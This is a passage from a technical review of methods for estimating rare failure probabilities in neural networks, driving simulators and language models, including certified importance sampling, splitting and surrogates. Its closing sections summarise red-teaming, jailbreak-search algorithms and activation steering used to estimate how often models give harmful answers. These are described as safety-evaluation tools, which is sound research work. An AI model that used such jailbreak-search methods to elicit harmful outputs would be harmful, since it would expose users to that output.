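A tester who can run more simulations can use the same draws to get closer to μ. The region outside the hull contains F and lies within S, so the weight bound B computed for S also holds there. Counting only the draws outside the hull gives an estimate of a smaller upper bound, but requires some comparisons. If the tester then runs the system on those draws and counts only real failures, any of the earlier formulas gives an upper confidence bound on μ itself.

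In the example with two inputs, sampling outside the hull gives a much tighter bound on the failure probability. Suppose the tester draws 10,000 inputs from p restricted to that region and runs the system on each. About 28 of them fail, which gives a binomial 95% upper confidence bound of 1.1×10⁻⁸. The hull alone gives a bound of 2.8×10⁻⁶, and the true value is 7.7×10⁻⁹. The confidence bound is valid, but this version has no efficiency certificate because the tester doesn't know in advance what share of the draws will fail.

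The supplement to *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* also describes the reverse method, which gives a lower bound on μ. If an input fails, every input above it fails too, so the tester raises the network's threshold until the predicted failure set lies inside the union of the regions above the failing tests. In the paper's two-dimensional illustration, the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.83. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of the smaller set. In the example above, one failing test at (4, 4) proves that μ is at least 1.0×10⁻⁹.

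### How the hull fares with more inputs

Boxes fit poorly when failures depend on many inputs together. Suppose failures fill a half-space of probability 10⁻⁸ and all d inputs contribute equally, as in a sum. The passing test that rules out the most probability then lies just short of the boundary, with every coordinate about 5.61/√d. The table shows how much of the input distribution lies outside the box that this test rules out.

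| Inputs | Each coordinate of the best test | Probability not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.61 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 3.97 | 7.2×10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 2.51 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 1.77 | 32% |
| 15 | 1.45 | 68% |

More tests fill in the rest slowly. A lemma in the supplement describes the gap that remains after n random tests. For tests spread uniformly over a cube with sides of length M, let

t = 3M [(ln n + ln(1/δ))/n]^(1/d).

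With probability at least 1−δ, the hull contains every input in the cube that would still pass if all its coordinates increased by t. At d = 15, a thousandfold increase in n shrinks t by at most a factor of about 1.6. With 10,000 tests and δ = 0.05, t is 1.9 times the side of the cube, so the lemma gives no guarantee. Bringing t below the side length takes about 320 million tests, which is roughly enough for naive sampling to certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁸.

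The lemma is a worst-case result, so the actual gap may be smaller. But even a small gap matters when failures are rare. Moving the boundary of the table's 15-input half-space inwards by a tenth of a standard deviation in every coordinate makes the half-space's probability nearly nine times as large.

A second theorem, for the trained network, bounds the chance that a Stage 1 draw passes but lies in S. The bound is a fraction whose numerator is small when the network family can fit the labels well and the sample is large enough to find a good fit. The denominator depends on the highest threshold that still captures every failure, minus t√d times the steepest slope of the best network. These requirements conflict because a network that separates failures sharply from passes has a steep slope. With 10,000 tests and 15 inputs, the denominator is positive only if the network's output changes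 by less than 0.14 over a distance of one side of the cube. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* notes that bounding the fit and the slope together appears to be an open problem.

The theorem also measures the excess under the distribution of the Stage 1 tests, which differs from p. A region that receives one test in a thousand could have a probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹² under p. The theorem therefore does not bound how many times larger than μ the final estimate may be.

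### Underestimates by rival methods

Arief and colleagues compared Deep-PrAE with two general-purpose samplers. The cross-entropy method repeatedly refits its proposal to the failures found so far, and multilevel splitting approaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. In a two-input problem with μ = 4.1×10⁻²⁴, the cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian gave an estimate about 50% too low, although its reported error was under 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A proposal that reached only one of two equally likely failure regions would also give an estimate 50% too low.

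The supplement reports a similar result for inputs that are not Gaussian. Three inputs are exponential, three follow generalized Pareto distributions with heavier tails, and the system fails when their sum exceeds 140. Naive sampling with 100 million draws estimated μ at 1.23×10⁻⁵. Deep-PrAE converted the inputs to normal variables by the percentile method described earlier, then trained a network on 5,000 labelled inputs spread uniformly between −5 and 5 in each coordinate. Before the threshold adjustment, the network classified only about 77% of inputs correctly.

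| Method | Estimate compared with μ | Reported relative error compared with naive sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-PrAE | 44% too high | 95% lower |
| Cross-entropy | 66% too low | 93% lower |
| Splitting | 48% too low | 94% lower |

Each of the three methods used 500,000 draws in total. A naive sample of that size contains about six failures, which gives a relative error of 40%. The cross-entropy method's reported error would then be roughly 3%, or 10% if the comparison refers to squared errors, and a reader could not tell from either figure that the estimate is 66% too low.

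Failures in this problem are common enough that naive sampling gives a comparably tight bound. With six failures in 500,000 draws, the binomial 95% upper confidence bound is 2.4×10⁻⁵, about 1.9 times μ, and it requires no assumption about the failure set. Deep-PrAE's estimate was 1.44 times μ. Its advantage is that it needs only 5,000 simulations, the labelled runs from Stage 1, if Stage 2 counts members of the learned set.

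In another test, the failures lie outside a five-dimensional ball and have a probability of about 1.18×10⁻⁸. The network approximates the round boundary with flat pieces, and the search found between 49 and 153 dominating points. Monotonicity holds here only for inputs that are above the ball's centre in every coordinate, because raising a coordinate from far below the centre can move a failing input into the ball.

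### A bound that the hull cannot explain

The supplement's random-walk experiment has ten independent Gaussian steps, and failure means that the walk's position exceeds 11 at some step. This failure set is monotone because a larger step raises every later position. Deep-PrAE used 30,000 draws across both stages, with Stage 1 inputs uniform between −4 and 4 in each coordinate. Its estimates exceeded the true value by a factor of up to 2.5, although their reported relative errors were below 5%. Deep-PrAE's least conservative estimate used 17,500 draws for Stage 1 and 12,500 for Stage 2. Naive sampling still had an error of 15% after a million draws.

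These estimates are too close to the true values to be probabilities of a set that provably contains every failure. Failure can be ruled out even at the centre of the input distribution, where every step is zero, only if some passing test has ten non-negative steps that sum to at most 11. About six uniform draws in a million meet this condition, so with 17,500 draws the hull contains the centre in only about one experiment in ten.

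Averaging the same calculation over the whole input distribution gives an upper limit on the hull's expected probability, equal to the number of tests times the chance that a given test passes and lies above a random input. This limit is about two-thirds if the standard deviation of a step is at most 1, and a larger standard deviation would have made naive sampling more accurate than it was. Any set that provably contains F must therefore hold at least a third of the input distribution on average. But the reported estimates are at most 2.5 times the failure probability, which is below 0.0005.

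The experiment must have used a higher threshold than κ̂, so the relaxed certificate does not apply to its results. They show that a classifier trained on 17,500 tests can overestimate a failure probability by a modest factor in ten dimensions, but not that the certified version can do the same.

### Is the driving problem monotone?

The 15 inputs in the driving test are changes in the lead driver's throttle, and crashes happen when the lead vehicle brakes harder than the following car can. In one crash in the supplement, the lead driver brakes repeatedly before the collision at 23 seconds. Lower inputs are therefore more dangerous, so reversing the sign of every input puts the problem in the form the method requires.

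The evidence for monotonicity is a set of two-dimensional plots. Each varies two of the first five inputs, holds the other 13 constant and marks which combinations cause a crash. The crash regions look monotone in every plot, at both braking strengths shown. But the plots cover at most 10 of the 105 possible pairs of inputs, and each shows only one setting of the remaining inputs. Arief and colleagues describe the task only as "close to" monotone.

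There is also a physical reason to doubt monotonicity. Suppose the lead driver speeds up and then brakes hard, causing a crash. If the driver had braked early instead, both cars might have been almost stationary by the time of the hard braking and would not have crashed. Lowering an early input would then have prevented the crash, which monotonicity rules out when lower inputs are the dangerous ones.

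The Stage 1 sample can be used to check the assumption without further tests, because a failing test that lies below a passing one in every coordinate refutes it. But if the inputs are independent and identically distributed, one is above the other in all 15 coordinates for only one pair in 16,384, on average. A sample of 10,000 tests contains 50 million pairs, of which about 3,000 can be compared this way, and many of those will be two passes or two failures, which cannot refute the assumption. The tester can construct comparable pairs deliberately, but no finite number of them proves that the assumption holds everywhere.

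An undetected violation can cause a large error because the hull is meant to cover the most likely inputs, and the target excludes any failure inside the hull. If a pocket of failures with probability 10⁻⁶ lies below a passing test, Deep-PrAE could certify an upper bound of 10⁻⁸ with high confidence, which would be too low by a factor of 100.

The driving results cannot reveal such an error either, because naive sampling produced no crashes to compare them with. The reported time saving over naive sampling, 400 seconds instead of 3.7 months, also depends on monotonicity.

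### Allowing safe pockets among the failures

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* relaxes the monotonicity assumption to allow "holes", pockets of passing inputs inside an otherwise monotone failure set. If a passing test lies in a hole, its box would rule out the failures below it. The method therefore discards any passing test that lies above a sampled failure. If the sample contains a failure below every point of every hole, none of the remaining tests comes from a hole, and their hull is safe to use.

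This happens with probability at least 1−δ if every hole is far enough inside the failure set. The required distance comes from the same lemma as before, so it shrinks only as n^(−1/d), up to a logarithmic factor. For 10,000 uniform tests and 15 inputs, the distance exceeds the side length of the cube, so no hole can satisfy the condition.

The relaxation still does not cover isolated failures among safe inputs, such as an unexpected failure near a system's normal operating conditions. If a small pocket of failures lies far below the main failure set, the safe inputs just above it count as a hole at the boundary, which violates the distance condition.

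### Growth conditions and known half-spaces

Deo and Murthy (2023), in *Achieving Efficiency in Black-Box Simulation of Distribution Tails with Self-Structuring Importance Samplers*, assume that, as inputs become extreme, the output behaves roughly like a fixed power of distance along each ray from the origin. This differs from the earlier limit on how much the output can change per unit of distance. Under the new assumption, failure sets at different high thresholds look like enlarged copies of one another, so a tester can study failures at a moderate threshold, where they are common, and stretch them outwards.

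Relying on growth helps in the two-tail problem, even though that problem is not monotone in either direction. Halving the threshold moves the failures from x ≥ 4 or x ≤ −3.6 to x ≥ 2 or x ≤ −1.8. A thousand naive draws contain about 23 of these failures on the right and 36 on the left. Doubling each one gives failures in both of the original tails, including the left tail that N(4,1) missed.

The condition holds for many models used in operations research and machine learning. Deo and Murthy list linear and integer programs, piecewise linear and quadratic objectives, and features computed by deep neural networks. A network of rectified linear units is eventually linear along every ray, so its output grows in proportion to distance along any ray where the slope is not zero. A tree ensemble's output is eventually constant along every ray, so the same argument is uninformative about its rare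 failures.

Growth conditions describe limiting behavior, so they support an efficiency certificate but do not bound the weights at any particular threshold. If the system also failed between −3.1 and −3.0, at a fixed location unrelated to the threshold, the enlarged copies would not show it. Monotonicity can also fail undetected, but when it holds, it gives a proven outer approximation at the threshold of interest.

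The strongest assumption is that the tester already knows half-spaces whose union is F, so no learning stage is needed. *Efficient simulation for expectations over the union of half-spaces* (Ahn and Kim, 2018) studies this setting. The random walk fits it exactly, with one half-space for each of its ten steps. The sum of the ten half-space probabilities is guaranteed to be an upper bound on μ, and it is less than 1.8 times μ at any step size consistent with the reported results. Computing this bound takes ten evaluations of the normal distribution function, and the result is closer to μ than some of the estimates that Deep-PrAE obtained from 30,000 draws.

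## Adaptive and learned proposals that carry no certificate

Testers of large predictors often have neither a formula that a solver can handle nor a good reason to assume monotonicity, so they usually let the sampler learn a proposal from the failures and near-failures it generates. Such samplers can be accurate, but there is no proof that they have found every kind of failure.

### The cross-entropy method

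The cross-entropy method picks a family of proposals, such as Gaussians or mixtures of them, and looks for the member closest to p_F, the input distribution restricted to F. It measures closeness by D, the relative entropy that roughly determines the sample size. Failures are too rare at first to fit a proposal to, so the method approaches them through lower thresholds:

1. Draw inputs from the current proposal, starting with p itself.
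2. Set a temporary threshold that, say, the top tenth of the outputs exceed. These draws are the elite.
3. Weight each elite draw by p/q and refit the proposal to the weighted elite by maximum likelihood.
4. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches γ, then compute μ̂ from a sample of the final proposal.

For a single Gaussian, refitting means taking the weighted mean and covariance of the elite samples. When failures lie only at x ≥ 4, the method therefore moves toward the Gaussian with the smallest D. The weights under that Gaussian are unbounded, so even a successful run gives the tester no finite B.

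An improved version replaces the hard cut between elite and other draws with a smooth weight that rises with the output. Every draw then contributes to the fit, and the weight gradually approaches the failure indicator. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) builds on this version.

### Multilevel splitting

Adaptive multilevel splitting writes the failure probability as a product of larger ones: the chance of passing a first threshold, the chance of passing a second given the first, and so on up to γ. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe the steps:

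1. Draw N inputs from p and compute the output for each.
2. Set the next threshold so that a fixed share s of the inputs exceeds it. Discard the others and replace them with copies of the survivors.
3. Move the copies by random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the threshold. The steps follow a Markov chain whose long-run distribution is p restricted to the region above the threshold.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches γ, and multiply the surviving shares together.

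If the moves produced independent inputs, each share would be a binomial proportion with squared relative error (1−s)/(sN), and these squared errors would approximately add. For failures at x ≥ 4, with N = 1,000 and s = 0.1, splitting needs four full rounds and a partial one. The relative error is then about 20%, and naive sampling needs about 830,000 draws to match it. The number of rounds grows only in proportion to log(1/μ), which makes the method attractive for very rare events. In practice the copies stay correlated, so the error is larger.

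### When the output gives no warning

Both algorithms rely on higher outputs leading towards failures. Suppose the predictor in the two-tail problem outputs g(x) = x for x > −3.6 and g(x) = 5 for x ≤ −3.6. Failure means g ≥ 4, so F is the same as before.

With 1,000 initial inputs, there is an 85% chance that none lies in the left tail. Splitting then moves to the right and estimates μ at about 3.17×10⁻⁵, six times too low. In most other runs, a single input starts in the left tail, survives every round and raises the estimate to around 10⁻³, about five times too high. Parulekar and Liu note that idealised splitting is unbiased, so the average over all runs is correct.

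The cross-entropy method with one Gaussian loses the left tail even when the first sample includes a failure there. With a single failure at −3.8 among about 100 elite draws, the fitted Gaussian has mean 1.7 and standard deviation 0.68. The left tail is 7.7 standard deviations from that mean, and no later samples fall there.

If the output rises gradually towards both tails, splitting follows both. Without that gradual rise, N initial draws are likely to find an isolated failure region only if its probability is about 1/N or more, consistent with the limit on uninformed sampling. Missed regions may also explain why both methods underestimated the failure probability in the Deep-PrAE tests.

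### Image classifiers and trained agents before 2025

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth, Teh and Kumar, 2019) applies splitting to image classifiers. It estimates how often random perturbations of an image violate a property such as correct classification, using a random walk to move the images. The method uses the classifier's scores to guide the search and learns no model of the failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that this method works on continuous inputs and still has to find inputs that fail.

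In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, also from 2019, Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor for reinforcement-learning agents. A good agent fails too rarely to provide training data, so they used failures of weaker versions of the same agent. They then ran scenarios with high predicted risk more often and weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. On simulated driving and humanoid control, the method found failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours instead of days. The estimate is unbiased if every scenario that can fail keeps a positive chance of selection. In a finite sample, however, the method can miss a failure that only the final agent has, because the predictor's training data contains no examples of it.

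*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha and colleagues, 2020) replaces the thresholds of splitting with a series of distributions that shift progressively towards failure. Neural networks learn to map each distribution onto the next, and the method estimates the ratios of successive normalising constants. Sinha and colleagues prove results about its statistical and computational efficiency. The series still follows a score, so an isolated pocket of failures is as hard to find as in the example above when the scores around it don't indicate that failure is near.

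In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (2024), Tit and Furon built proposals from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attack algorithm has altered slightly to cause an error. They tested the method on the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and acknowledge that it depends on the strength of the attack and can't handle the much larger images of ImageNet. The attack replaces the solver's first step, the search for the most likely failure, but without proof that the failure it finds is the closest or that no others matter. Many can matter, as in Bai and colleagues' small digit classifier, which had at least 100 dominating points.

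### Starting wide

Gao and Karniadakis's method, Safe-ICE, starts with a wide search to reduce the risk of missing a region. It draws its first sample from a heavy-tailed distribution, which reaches far from the centre in many directions. The heavy-tailed share shrinks towards zero as the smooth weight sharpens. Safe-ICE also starts with 20 mixture components and removes those it does not need.

The Safe-ICE experiments repeated each test 50 times, and most used 1,000 draws per round. One problem has two inputs and three failure regions. At its rarest setting, Safe-ICE's average estimate was off by 8%. The standard method's was off by 24% with three components and 31% with six, because it tended to miss the third region. With three components, its estimates varied by only 7% from run to run, so repeating the experiment would not have exposed the error.

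In another problem, two equally likely failure regions lie in opposite directions. At a failure probability of 8×10⁻¹¹, the standard method with two components had an average error of 23% and a run-to-run variation of 32%. One would expect both figures if about 45% of the runs found only one of the two regions and returned half the true value. Safe-ICE had an error of 0.01% and a variation of 5.5%. It remained accurate when the number of inputs rose to 20, at a failure probability of 3.8×10⁻⁸.

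Gao and Karniadakis state no guarantee for finite samples. The heavy-tailed share of draws helps the search, but it leaves the final weights unbounded because it has almost disappeared by the final sample, unlike the share of draws from p in a defensive mixture. Gao and Karniadakis add that the heavy tail brings little benefit in high dimensions, where nearly all inputs lie at about the same distance from the centre.

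### Surrogates in place of the system

When each run takes hours, even a few thousand are too many. A surrogate, a fast model fitted to a limited number of real runs, can then guide the sampler.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to predict how likely each input is to fail, and concentrates the proposal on the likely failures. A slowly shrinking share of draws still comes from p. The final estimate counts the failures the surrogate predicts in a large sample that takes little compute, and adds a correction from the real runs.

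The test problems have two to five inputs and failure probabilities between 4.7×10⁻⁶ and 0.023. For a loaded beam with four inputs, the estimate settled near the true value of 3.5×10⁻⁴ after about 75 runs. For a shaft with five inputs and a failure probability of 4.7×10⁻⁶, fewer than 100 runs were enough. On one of the two-input functions, a version that used only the real runs consistently underestimated the failure probability.

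Renganathan and Booth prove that the proposal converges to the ideal one, assuming the surrogate's error tends to zero. They also argue that the method "won't miss any failure regions" because the draws from p eventually reach everywhere, but this holds only in the limit. In their two-input tests, on average at most 150 of the 500 adaptive draws come from p. If a separate failure region has probability 10⁻³ and the surrogate does not indicate it, those draws and the five initial ones miss it at least 85% of the time.

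The correction also contributes less than it appears to, because a Gaussian process fitted without noise, as here, passes exactly through its training data. It therefore classifies every training run correctly, and the correction for those runs is zero. Only the newest batch of five runs can contribute, so the reported estimate comes almost entirely from the surrogate. The proof of unbiasedness assumes that the proposals are fixed in advance, so it does not cover a surrogate fitted to the same runs.

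In *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, Gao and Karniadakis (2026) use a neural network as the surrogate and extend the approach to 100 inputs. In each round, they draw candidates from the current proposal and run the real system on a few that lie close to the predicted failure boundary and differ from those already tested. For comparison, they also run it on candidates chosen at random.

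| Problem | Inputs | Reference value | Chosen candidates | Random candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four failure regions | 2 | 1.21×10⁻⁶ | 1.24×10⁻⁶ | 7.6×10⁻⁷ |
| Diffusion | 100 | 1.39×10⁻⁴ | 1.35×10⁻⁴ | 1.09×10⁻⁴ |
| Heating over time | 100 | 5.93×10⁻⁵ | 5.86×10⁻⁵ | 2.2×10⁻⁵ |
| Heat conduction | 100 | 7.63×10⁻⁵ | 7.57×10⁻⁵ | 4.39×10⁻⁵ |

The chosen candidates gave errors below 3%, with about 200 real runs per estimate. Random candidates gave estimates 22% to 63% too low. For the 100-input problems, the count of real runs spreads the 512 initial training runs over 50 repetitions. A single estimate on its own would take about 720 runs, still far fewer than the 4,100 or more that the sampler used without a surrogate.

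For the last two problems, the reference value comes from a longer run of the same kind of adaptive sampler, so a region that both samplers missed would not show up as an error. The references for the first two problems come from naive sampling, which makes those comparisons stronger evidence.

An older surrogate method, AK-MCS, estimated the diffusion probability as exactly zero. It had already met its stopping rule after 220 runs, because the surrogate predicted with high confidence that every input was safe. With no failures in 220 naive draws, the upper bound would have been 1.4%, which is valid but about 100 times the true value.

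Gao and Karniadakis bound the expected error by the surrogate's inaccuracy plus a sampling term. The bound assumes that the weights are bounded and that the proposal seldom produces outputs very close to the threshold. Its constants are unknown in practice, and Gao and Karniadakis caution that it does not guarantee convergence for an arbitrary adaptive proposal.

Tyagi, de Beer and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Structural Reliability Analysis in High Dimensions*, report low-variance estimates for a composite structure with even more inputs, up to 150. These are also failure probabilities of the surrogate, and their low variance does not measure how far the surrogate departs from the real structure.

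### Rare outputs of language models

A language model takes a sequence of tokens as input, where tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Token sequences have no hyperplanes or standard deviations, so dominating points have no direct counterpart for them.

Wu and Hilton studied the simplest version of the problem. They drew each input token independently from a known distribution and asked how often a small transformer's top choice for the next token would be a particular target. They used models with one, two and four layers. They ran 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs, which gave nearly exact probabilities for the more common targets. They then selected targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. At 10⁻⁹, the reference sample contains only about four occurrences of the target, so the reference value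 has a relative error of nearly 50%.

Two of their methods use importance sampling. The first keeps the tokens independent but raises the probability of those that, according to the model's gradients, increase the target's score. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, and can find combinations of tokens that increase the score only when they appear together. Each step of the walk adapts an algorithm for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

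The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal numbers, so they don't need to find an input that triggers the target. Quadratic logit decomposition records the model's final activations on random inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and counts how many would produce the target. The resulting estimate is accurate if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent. The second method, a simpler baseline, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

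Wu and Hilton found that both importance samplers did better than the decomposition, and that the bell curve was barely better than guessing one constant for all targets. The first sampler did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. Many raw estimates were zero, which their measure of error does not allow, so before scoring they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. A tester would not have those probabilities, so the ranking does not show how well the raw estimates would work in practice.

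Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison in 2026 with an error measure that allows zeros. Without the adjustment, both importance samplers often returned zero for the rarest targets, while the decomposition gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest targets. They also introduced a splitting method that moves through activations instead of text. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to each coordinate of the activations, then raises a threshold on the margin by which the target's score exceeds all others.

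Their method was less biased than the decomposition, but its errors varied more from target to target. Some of its estimates were far too low, mostly for inputs made of random hexadecimal characters. Parulekar and Liu traced these underestimates to the fitted distribution, whose tails did not match those of the real activations. More random steps would not have helped, because splitting was estimating the probability of a slightly different event.

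The best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalized. The measure Wu and Hilton used gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. The decomposition beats the new method on this measure because it tends to overestimate. When both kinds of error are penalized about equally, the new method wins or ties. But overestimating in these tests does not make the decomposition an upper confidence bound, since its error depends on how each model's activations are related.

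None of these estimates comes with a certificate at the stated budget. With no failures in 65,536 naive draws, the upper bound is 4.6×10⁻⁵, which is above every true probability in the test. For the first importance sampler, the largest possible weight over all inputs is easy to calculate as the product of the largest ratio at each position. Even if no ratio exceeded 1.2, the product over 33 tokens could reach 410. With no failures, the upper bound would then be 1.9%, much looser than the naive bound.

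### Whole answers and deployment forecasts

Harmful behaviour usually takes more than one token. Angell and colleagues (2026), whose work Parulekar and Liu summarise, estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt when it samples its answers at random. Their proposal is the same model with its activations pushed towards unsafe behaviour. Both versions assign a known probability to every token, so the tester can calculate a whole answer's importance weight exactly. The method needed far fewer samples than naive sampling.

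Small mismatches between the proposal and the natural harmful answers add up over a long answer. An average difference of 0.05 nats per token adds up to D = 10 nats over 200 tokens. By the earlier rule, a good estimate then takes roughly e¹⁰, or 22,000, answers. The proposal can also miss kinds of harmful answers that the push does not encourage.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) predict whether a model will show a rare behaviour when it receives many more queries than the tester can try. They estimate the probability that each test query elicits the behaviour, then use extreme value theory, the statistics of largest values, to extrapolate the highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries. They checked the forecasts against larger query sets and found that they could predict the emergence of harmful behaviours over up to three orders of magnitude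 in the number of queries.

The forecast assumes that the pattern continues. Suppose that one query in a million contains a phrase that almost always elicits the behaviour. A test of 10,000 queries has a 99% chance of including none of these queries, and its highest probabilities would then give no information about them. A deployment with 10 million queries would include about ten of them.

### Using the estimates

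The tester can confirm any failure these methods find by running the real system on it, so the methods are useful for debugging even when the estimated probability is wrong. Wu and Hilton note that they are closely related to red-teaming, the deliberate search for harmful outputs, because any such search can become an importance sampler if the tester can calculate the weights. Methods that work on activations do not provide the same evidence, because there may be no text that produces the activations they find.

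Some of the estimates also give valid lower bounds on μ through Markov's inequality. Wu and Hilton's first importance sampler does, because each batch uses a proposal that depends only on earlier batches, so the average is unbiased. Their random walk gives no such bound because its draws follow the intended distribution only in the long run. Estimates based on a surrogate or on fitted activations also fail to give one, since they may count failures that never occur. In those cases the tester can fix the final proposal, draw a fresh sample from it and run the real system on every draw. Markov's inequality then applies even if the surrogate was trained badly.

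Comparing two models is less reliable. If one controller fails only at x ≥ 4 and another also fails at x ≤ −3.6, a sampler that explores only the right tail gives the same estimate for both, although the second fails six times as often. Using the same proposal for both models makes the comparison more precise within the region the proposal covers. To prove that one model is safer, the tester needs an upper bound on its failure probability and a lower bound on the other's, and the adaptive samplers supply only the lower bound.

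A certified method can also use the draws in its first stage, to find candidate half-spaces for a verifier to check or, if monotonicity holds, to add passing tests to the hull. If the draws are poor, the final bound is still valid, but it is looser or the verifier's search takes longer. None of the methods supplies a proven outer approximation for the language models above, so a tester who wants a certified upper bound still has to use naive sampling.
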